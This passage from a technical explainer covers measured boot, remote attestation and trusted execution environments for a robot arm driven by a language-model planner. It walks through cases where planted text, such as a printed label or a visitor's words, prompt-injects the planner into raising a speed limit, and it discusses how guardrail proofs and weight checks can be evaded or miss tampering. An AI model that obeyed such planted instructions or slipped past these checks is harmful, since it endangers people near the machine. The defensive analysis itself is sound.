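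The safety controller is a separate computer, and the measurement chain on the robot's main computer does not automatically include it. The main computer's firmware can use a protocol called SPDM to collect measurements of some attached devices' firmware and configuration, and record them in PCRs 2 and 3. A safety controller would have to support this before those PCRs could reflect its 250 mm/s limit.

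### Refusing to start, and withholding a key

A computer that uses only measured boot starts normally even if its boot loader has been tampered with. TCG's principle is that a computer may enter any state, even an insecure one, but must report that state accurately.

Secure boot prevents unapproved code from running. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) explain in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* that each stage checks the manufacturer's or owner's signature on the next, and a single failed check halts start-up. Many computers use both secure boot and measured boot, because secure boot does not give another machine a record to examine and measured boot does not block anything. Secure boot usually checks only the code needed for start-up. If the policy file is unsigned, or nothing checks its signature, the computer will start no matter what speed limit the file contains.

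Sealing encrypts a secret so that the TPM will decrypt it only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. Lioy's example is BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which seals the disk's encryption key. If the packing arm's computer did the same, a replaced boot loader would change PCR 4, the TPM would not release the key, and the robot's programs would stay encrypted. The arm would then not start work, even if no other machine were checking it.

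Sealing is less helpful for the speed limit itself. The computer needs the disk key before it can read a policy file stored on that disk, so the release of the key cannot depend on the file's contents. The TPM also checks the PCRs only when software requests the key, so changing the file after the disk is unlocked does not lock the disk again.

### Files opened after start-up

Linux can continue measuring with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs open them. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the documentation for this part of Linux, the first entry in IMA's measurement list is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the list to the measurements from start-up. IMA then checks each file access against a list of rules. If a rule applies, it hashes the file, adds the hash to the measurement list and extends a PCR, typically PCR 10.

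Whether the speed limit gets into the record depends on the rules. Linux's default rules measure every program that runs and every file that the administrator account, root, opens for reading. They would cover the packing arm's policy file if the program that reads it runs as root. Many developers avoid running programs as root, for good reasons, and in that case somebody must write a rule for the file.

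IMA normally records a given hash only once, though a kernel build option can change this. If the limit goes from 250 to 900 mm/s and back to 250, and the program opens the file after each change, the list will contain one entry for each version and nothing to mark the return to 250. The list proves that the program opened the file with the higher limit at some point since start-up, but not which limit the arm has now.

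IMA can also refuse to open a file that fails a check, which the documentation calls appraisal. The simpler form stores an approved hash alongside each file and compares the two on every read. Some settings files have to change, so an administrator can let the kernel update the stored hash after a permitted write. With that setting on, appraisal would miss the change in case 1, where an adversary gets the planner to raise the limit. The planner's tool has permission to write to the file, so the kernel would store the hash of the 900 mm/s version and accept the file at the next read.

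Appraisal with signatures is stricter if the private key stays off the robot. Depending on the rules, the kernel either blocks opening the signed file for writing or allows the edit and then blocks reading the edited file, so the 900 mm/s limit never takes effect.

The planner could not change the tray size in that file either, so the developer would have to move tray sizes to an unsigned file. If the kernel refuses to read an altered file, the program must also handle the missing limit. If poorly designed, it might run the arm at full speed instead of keeping it still.

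### Between measurement and use

A hash describes a file at the moment it was measured, but the robot may use the contents much later. IMA logs a violation when a program opens a file for reading while another program has it open for writing, because the writer could change the file during the measurement. It also logs a violation when a program opens a file for writing after another has opened it for reading. In either case, the recorded hash may not match what the program read.

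Changes to values in memory are a bigger gap. Programs commonly read a settings file once and keep its values in memory. If an intruder changes the speed variable inside the running program from 250 to 900, the file, the measurement list and PCR 10 all stay the same. According to the *IMA and EVM Concepts* documentation, IMA cannot detect such changes. Lioy says configuration is easy to include in the measurements when it is in a file and difficult when it is in memory. The slides recommend measuring configuration files whenever a program loads or reloads them, and add that measuring settings in memory requires suitable firmware or a suitable host.

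*PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) keeps measuring software while the system runs. It runs on ARM processors with TrustZone, which isolates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), from the rest of the system's software, including Linux. PDRIMA runs inside the TEE and checks the TEE's own kernel and applications, but not ordinary Linux files.

PDRIMA hashes each component when it loads and keeps the result as a baseline. It also intercepts certain calls to and within the TEE. If more than a set interval has passed since the last check, it hashes the component again and compares the result with the baseline. If the hashes differ, it blocks the call or raises an alert, depending on its rules. PDRIMA records the results in a log and in four software registers, which it updates using the same extend rule as a TPM.

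The delays were modest even on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a fairly old and slow board. The TEE started in 376 ms with PDRIMA, instead of 285 ms. Loading a 51 KB application took 63 ms without PDRIMA, 80 ms with measurement, and 88 ms when PDRIMA also compared the result with an approved hash. Most applications load once, so an operator would hardly notice the delay.

For the packing arm, this would help only if the developer moved the speed check into the TEE. Even then, the repeated check covers only the program's static parts, which should never change while it runs. It would cover a limit of 250 written into the program as a constant, but probably not a limit that the program read from a file into a variable.

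Mao and Chang also exclude attacks that exploit the time between a check and the use of what it checked. If PDRIMA checked every ten seconds, an adversary with precise timing could make a change just after one check and undo it just before the next. In that time, an arm at full speed could cross the bench several times. More frequent checks would shorten this window, but Lioy puts the practical interval for repeated attestation with a TPM at some seconds because TPMs are slow.

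Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements without a restart. A special instruction stops everything else on the computer, measures a chosen piece of code and runs it from a known state. This removes doubts about what happened earlier, but the interruption would be awkward while the computer is controlling a robot arm.

### Updates that change the hash

Legitimate changes, such as a new tray size or a security update to the kernel, also produce new hashes. If a plant treats every new hash as an attack, its staff will soon ignore the alarms.

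With sealing, an unplanned update can lock the owner out. Arch Linux's *systemd-pcrlock* manual page describes a tool, still marked experimental, that predicts the PCR values of approved start-ups and has the TPM release keys only for those. After a firmware update, the predictions are wrong. CS50's *systemd-pcrlock*, a copy of the manual page, recommends loosening the policy before the update and making a new one afterwards. Until the new policy is in place, the TPM accepts more start-ups than usual, so it would be sensible to schedule updates and have someone responsible present.

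Another option is to record who signed a piece of code instead of its hash. Every version from the same supplier then produces the same measurement, so updates do not change it. However, TCG notes that reliable suppliers sometimes release code with security flaws, and the signer's identity alone does not distinguish a flawed version from a repaired one. TCG suggests recording both the signer and the details of the code.

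In a rollback attack, an adversary restores an old version of signed software that has a known flaw. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (openSUSE, 2026) describes this weakness in disk encryption that relies on a signed list of acceptable PCR values. The signature on an old list stays valid, so someone can copy the old start-up files back and the TPM will still release the key. openSUSE prefers to store the policy in the TPM's own memory, which prevents this but requires a TPM feature introduced in 2016 that some devices still lack.

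PDRIMA deals with rollback by giving each approved component a minimum version number and rejecting anything older. The same rule could apply to a signed settings file, so that an old file with a 400 mm/s limit from before the bench was moved would fail the check even though its signature is valid.

### Adding measured boot to a Raspberry Pi 4

Many small robots, including the voice-controlled arm mentioned at the start, use Raspberry Pi computers. *Trustworthy Secure and Measured Boot on a Raspberry Pi 4* (Woltjen, Jakobi and colleagues, June 2026) describes how to give this model a measured boot. The official boot loader supports secure boot but has no driver for a TPM, so it cannot record measurements in one. Its source code is closed, so outsiders cannot add the driver.

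The team's solution uses a TPM 2.0 and a second boot loader, the open-source U-Boot. The official boot loader checks the owner's signature on U-Boot before starting it. U-Boot then measures the description of the board's hardware and its own settings into PCR 1, the Linux kernel into PCR 8 and the kernel's first files into PCR 9. Some Raspberry Pi-based industrial computers, such as the Revolution Pi 4, include a TPM, but others, such as the EdgeBox RPi 200, do not.

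PCR 0 records only U-Boot's version string, not a hash of its code. An altered U-Boot could therefore report the right version and then send the TPM false measurements of everything that loads after it. Only the official boot loader's signature check prevents this, so this measured boot is no stronger than the secure boot before it.

That makes the signing key very important, and the owner of this board cannot replace it after burning a hash of the public key into the chip. Anyone who obtains a leaked private key can sign a malicious U-Boot, and the owner cannot revoke the key. The board also doesn't enforce a minimum version, so an attacker can reinstall an old official boot loader with a known flaw. Woltjen and colleagues suggest separate keys for each device or customer, which would at least limit how many robots one leak affects.

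The other drawbacks mostly involve extra work. Setting up the system takes much more effort than installing ordinary Linux. If the owner also wants U-Boot to refuse an unsigned kernel, the kernel becomes part of a special signed image, and the usual package updates no longer work. The device's manufacturer would normally have to sign every update. This seems acceptable for a factory robot that rarely changes, but less so for one in a laboratory where students install something new every week.

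Woltjen and colleagues left IMA for future work. If a packing arm used the same setup, its TPM would record a measurement of the kernel but not of the speed limit.

### Attacks on the TPM

TCG describes the protections of a TPM that has passed a security evaluation and has not been physically modified. Lioy calls TPMs tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof, and how well they resist tampering depends on the type. A TPM on a separate chip has its own tamper-resistant package. One built into a larger chip need not have such protection, and a firmware TPM is software that runs in the processor's trusted execution environment.

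Attacks on TPMs break one of the assumptions behind their design. When the TPM is a separate chip, one assumption is that nobody interferes with the messages it exchanges with the processor over wires on the circuit board. A person with access to the board and the right equipment can intercept these messages. Woltjen and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model, along with opening the chip and deliberately causing faults in it.

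A firmware TPM relies on the TEE's isolation, but researchers have found many exploitable flaws in TEEs, which is partly why Mao and Chang built PDRIMA. Every type of TPM also needs the software inside it to be correct. TCG says its own reference code probably still contains errors despite extensive testing, and that one of them could allow an attack.

The published responses are independent certification and repairs. TCG requires that only the TPM's own protected functions can change its firmware. TCG's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which sets out what evaluators check, removes the outdated hash function SHA-1 and tightens the requirements for how makers handle reported flaws. This should help with faulty firmware. It does much less against physical attacks on the TPM, but nobody can carry those out by talking to the robot, and an attacker with physical access to the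 circuit board has simpler ways to make the robot dangerous.

Weak cryptography would affect these techniques unequally. Measured boot uses hash functions, while secure boot and the TPM's signed reports also need signatures. If elliptic-curve signatures are as weak as Valsorda suspects, an adversary might forge a firmware signature or a report on any system that uses them, but the PCRs would still hold the correct values. D'Onghia and Lioy, who were concerned with future quantum computers, recommend SHA-384 or stronger for the measurements. For secure boot they prefer signatures built from hash functions, because cryptographers understand these better than the newer alternatives.

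### How the four cases fare

In case 1, the planner raises the limit in the policy file to 900 mm/s. Measured boot alone does not detect this change. If an IMA rule covers the file, IMA records the new hash when the program next opens the file, which is also when the new limit can first take effect. The arm then runs with the higher limit until somebody checks the record and acts. That person will see that the file changed, but not that a printed label persuaded the planner to change it. Of the techniques described here, only appraisal with signatures would stop the new limit from taking effect.

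None of them detects case 2, where the limit exists only in the prompt. IMA could measure the file that contains the prompt, but the adversary never changes that file.

The same goes for case 3. The arm runs approved software with approved settings, and the TPM's record is accurate.

Measured boot is most useful in case 4, where an intruder alters the robot's software. Replaced firmware, a new boot loader or a different kernel changes a PCR at the next start, and the intruder cannot change it back. Detecting an edited policy file still requires an IMA rule that covers the file. Measured boot is weaker against an intruder who takes over the running kernel, who can alter limits in memory or switch off further measurement. The earlier measurements remain in the TPM, but they describe the robot as it was before the break-in.

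## Remote attestation and how a verifier judges the evidence

A TPM's record is useful only if something compares it with the values an approved robot should produce. In remote attestation, another machine makes the comparison, because an intruder who controls the robot's computer could falsify the result.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out standard names for the parties. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but this document is informational and leaves the exact messages to other specifications. The attester is the device under examination, here the packing arm's main computer. The verifier judges the evidence and could be a server elsewhere in the plant. The relying party, here the computer that assigns packing jobs, acts on the result. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect.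 An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence. One machine or company can have several of these roles.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the safety engineer has approved a policy file with a limit of 250 mm/s. In the made-up example of the extend rule, that file had the digest a41f and left the register at e260. An exchange could then go as follows, with the TPM's part taken from *DDS Security+* (Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer, 2024).

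1. The verifier sends the arm's computer a nonce, a random number used only once, such as 9b20.
2. The computer asks its TPM for a quote, which is a signed report containing the nonce and a single hash of the chosen PCRs. A copy of yesterday's quote would contain yesterday's nonce, so an intruder cannot reuse it.
3. The computer sends the quote to the verifier, along with the PCR values and the event log.
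4. The verifier checks the signature. The private key never leaves the TPM in readable form, so other software on the computer cannot forge a quote. A certificate links the key to this particular device, so a quote from a different robot fails too.
5. The verifier hashes the PCR values and compares the result with the hash in the quote. It also repeats the calculation in the event log to see whether it leads to e260. This exposes an edited log or a false list of PCR values.
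6. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values. The digest a41f is on its list, but 09d2, from the file with a limit of 1500 mm/s, is not.
7. The verifier sends its result to the computer that assigns the jobs, which decides whether to give the arm any work.

Birkholz and colleagues also allow the verifier in step 6 to check that a value lies within a range instead of requiring an exact match. If the evidence contained the speed limit itself, the verifier could accept any limit up to 250 mm/s, and an operator could slow the arm down without causing an alarm. A hash of the file does not allow a range check, because limits of 249 and 251 mm/s give unrelated hashes.

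The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to limit their age:

age of measurement ≤ (time of judgement − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

The verifier's clock times the interval from sending the nonce to judging the evidence, and the arm's computer times the interval from measuring the policy file to signing, so the two clocks do not have to agree. If those intervals are two seconds and six hours, the measurement is at most six hours and two seconds old. The verifier has to trust the computer about the six hours. In that time, somebody could have changed the limit in the running program's memory, because of the gap between measurement and use described earlier.

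A compromised arm could also forward the verifier's challenge to a healthy arm of the same model and return the healthy arm's quote. This works if the verifier accepts any robot from the right manufacturer, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that such a policy is unsuitable when only particular devices should have access. Checking for the individual arm's key prevents this attack. But an impostor on the network could still relay a genuine quote from the right arm and then continue the conversation in the arm's place. To prevent that, the quote must be tied to the connection.

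### Who maintains the reference values

The verifier can judge evidence reliably only if its list of approved measurements is correct. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an attacker who can change these reference values or the rules for judging evidence compromises the whole process, even if every signature is genuine.

In *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024) used Keylime, an open-source attestation system, to check computers before they joined a cluster run by Kubernetes, which distributes software across many machines. When the team started a laptop with a kernel that the system administrator had not listed, the verifier reported the failure within seven seconds and the laptop did not receive the credentials it needed to join. The design treats the administrator as fully trusted, so anyone with that person's account could have listed the kernel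 first.

This matters in case 1, where the planner has a tool for editing the policy file. Each time the planner edits the file for a new tray size, the file's hash changes and the verifier raises an alarm. A developer tired of these alarms might add a script that sends the new hash to the verifier after each edit. If the planner then follows an instruction on a printed label and raises the speed limit to 900 mm/s, the script registers the altered file as approved. The TPM's evidence is accurate and the file matches its reference value, but no authorized person has looked at the new limit.

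So the route used to change a safety-relevant setpoint must not also allow changes to its reference value. At the packing bench, this is another reason to keep tray sizes in a separate file and to put the safety engineer in charge of the reference value for the speed limit.

### Evidence in the robot's messaging layer

Programs on ROS 2 robots exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard. Its optional security features check each participant's certificate and encrypt the messages. A certificate identifies a participant but does not show what software it is running, so Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer added TPM evidence to show this.

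DDS sets up a secure connection with a three-message handshake, in which the two participants exchange nonces, certificates and temporary public keys, and derive a shared encryption key from them. Wagner and colleagues have the TPM sign a hash of this material along with the PCR values. An impostor who passes on another participant's quote lacks the matching temporary private key and so can't take part in the encrypted conversation. The team checked the design with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties of protocols.

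A verifier normally chooses which PCRs it wants to see, but neither participant in this handshake knows who the other is until it is under way. Wagner and colleagues therefore let the attester choose. A compromised robot could try to omit the PCR that would reveal the compromise, but each participant has a permission file that lists the PCRs that must be present and their expected values. The file is signed by a certificate authority, a trusted issuer of signatures. If the evidence is missing or does not match, the other participant refuses to communicate.

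This arrangement has two weak points. Reference values are optional so that older devices can stay on the network, but a participant whose permission file has none can connect no matter what software it runs. Each participant also supplies its own permission file, so it could present an outdated one to bring back old reference values for as long as the file's signature remains acceptable, much like the rollback attacks on signed software.

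Wagner and colleagues measured the time needed to connect on a laptop with a separate TPM chip:

| Type of handshake | One connection | Eight connections in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates only | 340 ms | 520 ms |
| One participant attests | 520 ms | 1.8 s |
| Both participants attest | 710 ms | 3.2 s |

Almost all the extra time goes into creating and signing quotes. A TPM can make only one quote at a time, so a robot with dozens of programs would probably start noticeably more slowly. Once the programs are connected, attestation does not delay their messages. The team left integration with ROS 2 itself for later work.

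The design is fast because it checks only once, so if the speed limit changes after the handshake, the existing connection continues. The design is also better suited to firmware than to a policy file. The team's example lists a fixed value for PCR 10, where Linux records the files that programs open, but programs may open files in a different order at each start, which changes that value. A verifier with the event log could check the files one by one, but this handshake sends only the PCR values.

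*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) tested attestation on a real ROS 2 robot, a TurtleBot3. A TPM check before each mission added 314 ms to start-up and kept unregistered robots out of the fleet. But the robot's messages were unencrypted, and in one experiment an attacker on the wireless network replaced its speed commands. The earlier check did not prevent this because the robot's software was unchanged. Network delay and packet loss also looked normal.

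Gonzales and colleagues caught the attack by adding small random delays to the command packets and checking their statistical pattern on arrival. This method detected the altered commands in all 20 trials with an attack and correctly reported no attack in 19 of the 20 trials without one. They chose it because they consider encryption too slow for the control loops of small robot computers. Wagner and colleagues' binding would address the weakness more directly where the computer is fast enough for encryption.

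*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that DDS security protects messages in transit but does not establish that the data in them match the robot's physical state.

### Checking while the machine runs

A single check at start-up becomes less informative the longer a robot runs. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating the check. MITRE, an American research organisation, published the framework as a draft in May with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It covers software inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), including gateways that link office and factory networks, and some industrial controllers, but it was not written for robots.

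The framework divides evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware, its firmware and the start-up chain. The image layer covers the software loaded on top, such as the kernel and application packages, and compares it with approved versions. Both layers give either a pass or a fail. The runtime layer is the one the system checks repeatedly. These checks look for changes to important kernel structures, unexpected programs and unusual network connections. They can also give an alert, which notifies the operator but leaves the machine's access in place. If any active layer fails, the whole machine fails.

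The usual arrangement sends all the evidence to a remote verifier. Spina and colleagues instead use a "split verifier", in which the program that judges the evidence runs inside the TEE or right next to it. Only the signed verdict leaves the machine. This keeps details of the software private and saves bandwidth, since a thorough kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory. The framework requires published verdicts to be signed with one of NIST's post-quantum schemes, which should be a good choice given the recent doubts about elliptic curves.

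The drawback is that outsiders must trust a judgement made on the machine they are worried about, where a tampered verifier could sign a pass for anything. Spina and colleagues recommend adding a hash of the verifier's own rules and reference values to the evidence. In *Who Appraises the Appraiser?*, Eckel, Gkoktsis and Horn (2025) likewise require each local verifier to be attested. Their results can also mark a component as unknown. This would be useful for a packing arm whose safety controller cannot produce evidence, because a pass for the main computer should not be mistaken for a pass for the whole arm.

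The framework's most useful idea for case 1 is its two-tier list of reference values. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring programs, and customers cannot override them, even with an administrator's account. Customers approve only their own applications. This is meant to stop a malicious insider from approving a modified kernel. A plant that put its speed limits in the protected tier would close the route through the developer's script, although Spina and colleagues do not discuss speed limits.

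By default, the runtime check runs every 60 seconds. An arm with a raised limit could make many moves in that time. More frequent checks use more of the computer's capacity, and the framework requires that gathering evidence not delay industrial control loops. It also lets an authorized party request an immediate check, for example after a suspicious event.

Spina and colleagues suggest that the runtime layer could detect altered setpoints through unexpected connections to industrial controllers or unusual patterns of commands. But they also acknowledge that the framework does not detect attacks that change only a program's data, such as switching a user's status to administrator. Changing a speed variable from 250 to 900 is an attack of this kind, so the framework would detect it only if the intruder also did something else unusual.

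### Containers and code written on the spot

Many robot developers package each program in a container with the files it needs. Containers on one computer share its kernel but are otherwise isolated, so a developer can update one without disturbing the rest. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Transparency and Trust in Remote Attestation*, Eckel (2025) argues that traditional attestation concentrates on monolithic systems and overlooks containers, virtual machines, interpreters and hardware integrity.

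According to the Linux Plumbers Conference talk *In Containers We Trust?* (2023), Linux does not separate its file measurements by container, so a verifier cannot use them to judge one container on its own. If the planner and the speed-limit program run in separate containers on the arm's computer, their measurements go into the same list and the same PCR, and the verifier may not be able to tell which container a file belongs to. The talk presented a way to measure containers individually without changing the host's operating system.

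Interpreted code is harder still. Python programs run through an interpreter, which reads a script and carries out its instructions. Measuring the interpreter confirms that it is genuine but doesn't verify the script. Linux can measure a script stored in a file, but Spina and colleagues warn that such measurements may miss code that a program loads or generates while running. They recommend monitoring the program's behaviour as well.

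This matters for language-controlled robots because some planners write Python for each request. Even if Linux measured every new script, the verifier would have no reference value for it, since nobody could have approved the script before the planner wrote it. Attestation can cover the software that produces and runs the script, but the script itself needs some other check. Eckel built working prototypes for attesting containers and interpreters, which should make that software easier to cover.

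### When attestation fails

Published responses mostly restrict what a device can do on a network. Birkholz and colleagues mention reducing its access, taking it out of service or marking it for repair. Wagner and colleagues' participants refuse to communicate with it, and Thijsman and colleagues withdraw its permissions in the cluster. Spina and colleagues revoke the keys that the software needs to read its data, which leaves the software "inert", and recommend installing a fresh copy instead of repairing the old one.

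These responses are sensible for a server, but a robot may be moving when they take effect. In Gonzales and colleagues' experiments, cutting the wireless link made the robot veer off its planned path because it no longer received instructions. Refusing to communicate with a moving robot could have the same effect unless something on board stops it safely.

The packing arm's safety controller can bring it to a controlled stop, but even that can be a problem. If the response disabled the standard controller on a Universal Robots arm, a person could be left pinned, because that controller backs the arm away after it has pressed too hard. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a timer that restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results. It is meant for computers that malicious software has taken over, and restarting a robot's computer mid-movement would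 need similar care.

A failed attestation is much easier to deal with before the robot starts work. Gonzales and colleagues attest the robot before its mission, so a robot that fails does not join the fleet. Birkholz and colleagues propose that potentially dangerous equipment should accept commands only from attested senders. The arm would then be the relying party, and the planner's computer would be the attester. If the planner's computer failed attestation, the arm could reject its commands while its own controllers kept working.

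Automatic responses also give an adversary a way to stop production. Under Spina and colleagues' framework, a machine that sends no evidence for two reporting intervals, or two minutes by default, counts as having failed. This prevents an intruder from hiding a bad result by staying silent, but jamming the network can then shut down a machine that has not been tampered with. Spina and colleagues explicitly leave attacks on availability out of scope, and Wagner and colleagues leave them to future research. Under the milder alert verdict, the robot continues while a person investigates. That seems reasonable for an unfamiliar network connection, but less so for a speed limit of 900 mm/s.

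Birkholz and colleagues leave the decision to the relying party's owner, so the plant has to decide in advance which failures justify stopping the robot and how it should stop.

### How a verifier would judge the four cases

In case 1, the verifier detects the raised limit if Linux measures the policy file and the planner's tool cannot change the reference value. If the verifier checks every minute, the arm may use the new limit for up to a minute before the change is detected. A system that checks only when programs connect may not detect the change until the next restart. If a script updates the reference value automatically, the altered file passes.

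The verifier would approve the robot in cases 2 and 3, because every file it checks is still the approved version. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of this kind of attestation, although their framework measures the files that configure a model's guardrails.

Remote attestation helps most in case 4. An intruder who replaces the firmware or kernel cannot produce a matching quote after the next start, so the plant can keep the robot from working. An edited policy file gets the same verdict as in case 1, and a change made only in memory still escapes detection. An intruder who steals an engineer's password may also avoid detection if that account can approve new reference values.

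## Attesting the model, the prompt and the guardrail

Attestation can give good evidence that the computer running a packing arm's planner loaded the approved model and prompt, and that a guardrail ran. It gives no evidence that the arm's next command is safe, though a plant manager who hears that the planner is "attested" could take the word to mean any of these things.

The reason lies in what the hardware signs. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement σ from a trusted execution environment (TEE) as:

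σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

When a visitor's words cause the planner to stop slowing the robot near people, those words reach the model as ordinary input, like a request for a tray. The code, the weights (the model's learned numbers) and the prompt don't change, so their hashes don't either. Some systems also sign a hash of the input and the output. This links a full-speed command to the words that led to it, but the signature is valid whether or not the command is safe.

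### Checking the model's weights

Weights are stored in files, so the simplest check is to hash them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a cloud service whose software image contains the expected hashes of the model's files. The hardware attests the image, and a start-up program compares the downloaded weights with those hashes before it lets the model load. The prompt is also a file and can be checked the same way. Duddu and He bind the model, the system prompt (the developer's fixed text), the inputs and the output in one attestation.

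A hash at start-up doesn't detect later changes to the weights in memory, and hashing gigabytes repeatedly would slow down a robot's computer. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks small samples instead. It is meant for manufacturers who sell devices with a language model installed and want to stop resellers from replacing the model.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes it to the next. Before sale, the manufacturer adjusts the layers very slightly so that, for certain secret inputs, each layer's output encodes part of a signature unique to the device. The check then runs on the device as follows:

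1. After every 100 tokens (word fragments) that the model writes, a timer in the TEE requests a check.
2. The TEE chooses a few layers at random, and the system copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE gives each of these layers its secret input and decodes the signature from the output.
4. If every bit matches, the model continues. Otherwise the device resets.

Because each round covers only a few layers, an adversary who has altered others may escape. The chance of escaping every check is:

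P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

Here M is the number of layers, t the number altered, k the number checked per round and r the number of rounds. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the adversary has altered four of a model's 36 layers and the TEE checks four at a time, the chance that the alteration goes undetected is 61% after one round and 0.7% after ten. If the adversary alters only one layer, the chance is still 31% after ten rounds, by which time the model has written 1,000 tokens, enough for several trays.

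The team tested models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an ARM processor. Every layer with a signature passed the check, and every layer of the unmarked models failed. Retraining four of the 32 layers in a Llama 3 model made those four fail, and retraining the whole model made all 32 fail. On average, the checks made the model 8% to 9% slower and increased energy use by about 7%. Running the entire model inside the TEE, the main alternative, increased the running time by 473% to 626%.

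These results depend on a trusted operating system, which reports any change to the memory that holds the weights. An intruder who controls the kernel, as in the worst version of case 4, is therefore outside AttestLLM's threat model. The check also uses its own stored inputs, so it would pass regardless of what the prompt contained or what anyone had said to the arm.

*TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole model with a single token. The verifier sends a secret random number to the device's trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses it to alter a few hundred weights temporarily. The model processes the token, and the TEE returns a signed hash of the last layer's activations and the output probabilities. The verifier does the same with its own copy of the model and compares the two hashes. An intruder cannot compute the correct hash in advance because it depends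 on the secret number.

This method was 7 to 30 times faster than hashing the full model on two small NVIDIA computers of the kind used in robots, and up to 127 times faster on a desktop with a graphics card. It detected every backdoor and every targeted attack that the team tried, including one that ruined a model by flipping a single bit. But it detected a single randomly chosen flip only about 70% of the time and reached 100% only when seven bits were flipped, whereas a full hash would catch every flip. The models tested, RoBERTa and two sizes of GPT-2, are tiny compared with a 2026 planner.

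None of these methods would reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved model.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

The company that installed the packing arm might promise that a guardrail inspects every plan, then switch it off to save time. The plant would have no easy way to notice. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this problem for online chat agents. Their system works in six steps:

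1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its tool calls.
2. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which records a measurement *m*, a hash of the wrapper.
3. The developer then loads the agent itself, with its private system prompt. The TEE does not measure this part, so the developer can keep it secret.
4. A user sends a request *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and returns a response *r*.
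5. The TEE signs a document that contains *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
6. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, and compares *d* with a hash of the request and response.

If everything matches, the published wrapper produced this response to this request. The team tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. The checks detected tampering in all 10 trials with an altered guardrail, all 100 with an altered document and all 100 with an altered response.

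Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer with a TEE. In one test, the average response time rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Signing added another 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent, because the TEE has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. An operator could probably tolerate the delay before each tray, although it would add up over a shift.

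The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in the team's test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Each unsafe message it missed could still have come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail, find a jailbreak that defeats it and present genuine proofs to users. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their system should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

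The proof also covers less of the guardrail than its name suggests. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the TEE measured the code that called it but not the guardrail model's weights. In the version for chat, the signed document leaves out the request, so it cannot link a response to the instruction behind it. Since the TEE does not measure the agent, an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only agents that consist of text. A robot planner that writes and runs Python would then have to run its scripts outside the TEE.

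For the packing arm, the system prompt matters most, and it is not measured. It would contain the 250 mm/s limit of case 2, which the developer could delete without affecting the proof. For the proof to cover the limit, a plant would need to move the prompt into the measured wrapper, where it would no longer be secret.

### What a trusted execution environment stops

TEEs were designed to protect software from whoever runs the computer. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of TEEs for AI agents, sort the possible adversaries into four classes:

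| Adversary | What a TEE helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants hostile text | Keeps data inside the TEE hidden from the computer's operator | Whether the model follows the text, and whether its plan is safe |
| Another customer on the same hardware | Isolates the agent better than an ordinary virtual machine | Leaks through timing and shared components |
| Whoever runs the computer or cloud | Stops that party from reading or changing the weights, prompt and running code | Refusal of service, a return to an old saved state, and data that has left the TEE |
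| A compromised agent that works with the planner | Identifies the agent and its software | Whether the agent's messages are true |

Case 2 belongs in the first row. Forough and colleagues explain how agents differ from ordinary software. In a conventional program, the code determines what happens and the data cannot rewrite it, whereas an agent's model selects actions based on the text it receives. The limits on what the agent may do are often sentences in that same text. An adversary can therefore change the agent's behaviour through the meaning of a message, without violating any access control that hardware could enforce.

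The survey also states that protection ends where data leaves the TEE. Once the planner has sent a movement command, the command's effects depend on the rest of the robot, so protecting the planner more thoroughly would not have slowed the arm down.

Memory is also a practical obstacle. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, many of the small ARM processors in robots have TEEs with only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 GB even when compressed to 4 bits each. AttestLLM therefore checks samples, and even that needed extra protected memory. NVIDIA's H100 processors can protect a complete large model and lose only 4% to 8% of their throughput, but they are designed for data centres. The strongest protection for a planner is therefore available mainly in the cloud, where the robot's owner has the least control.

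### When the planner is a cloud service

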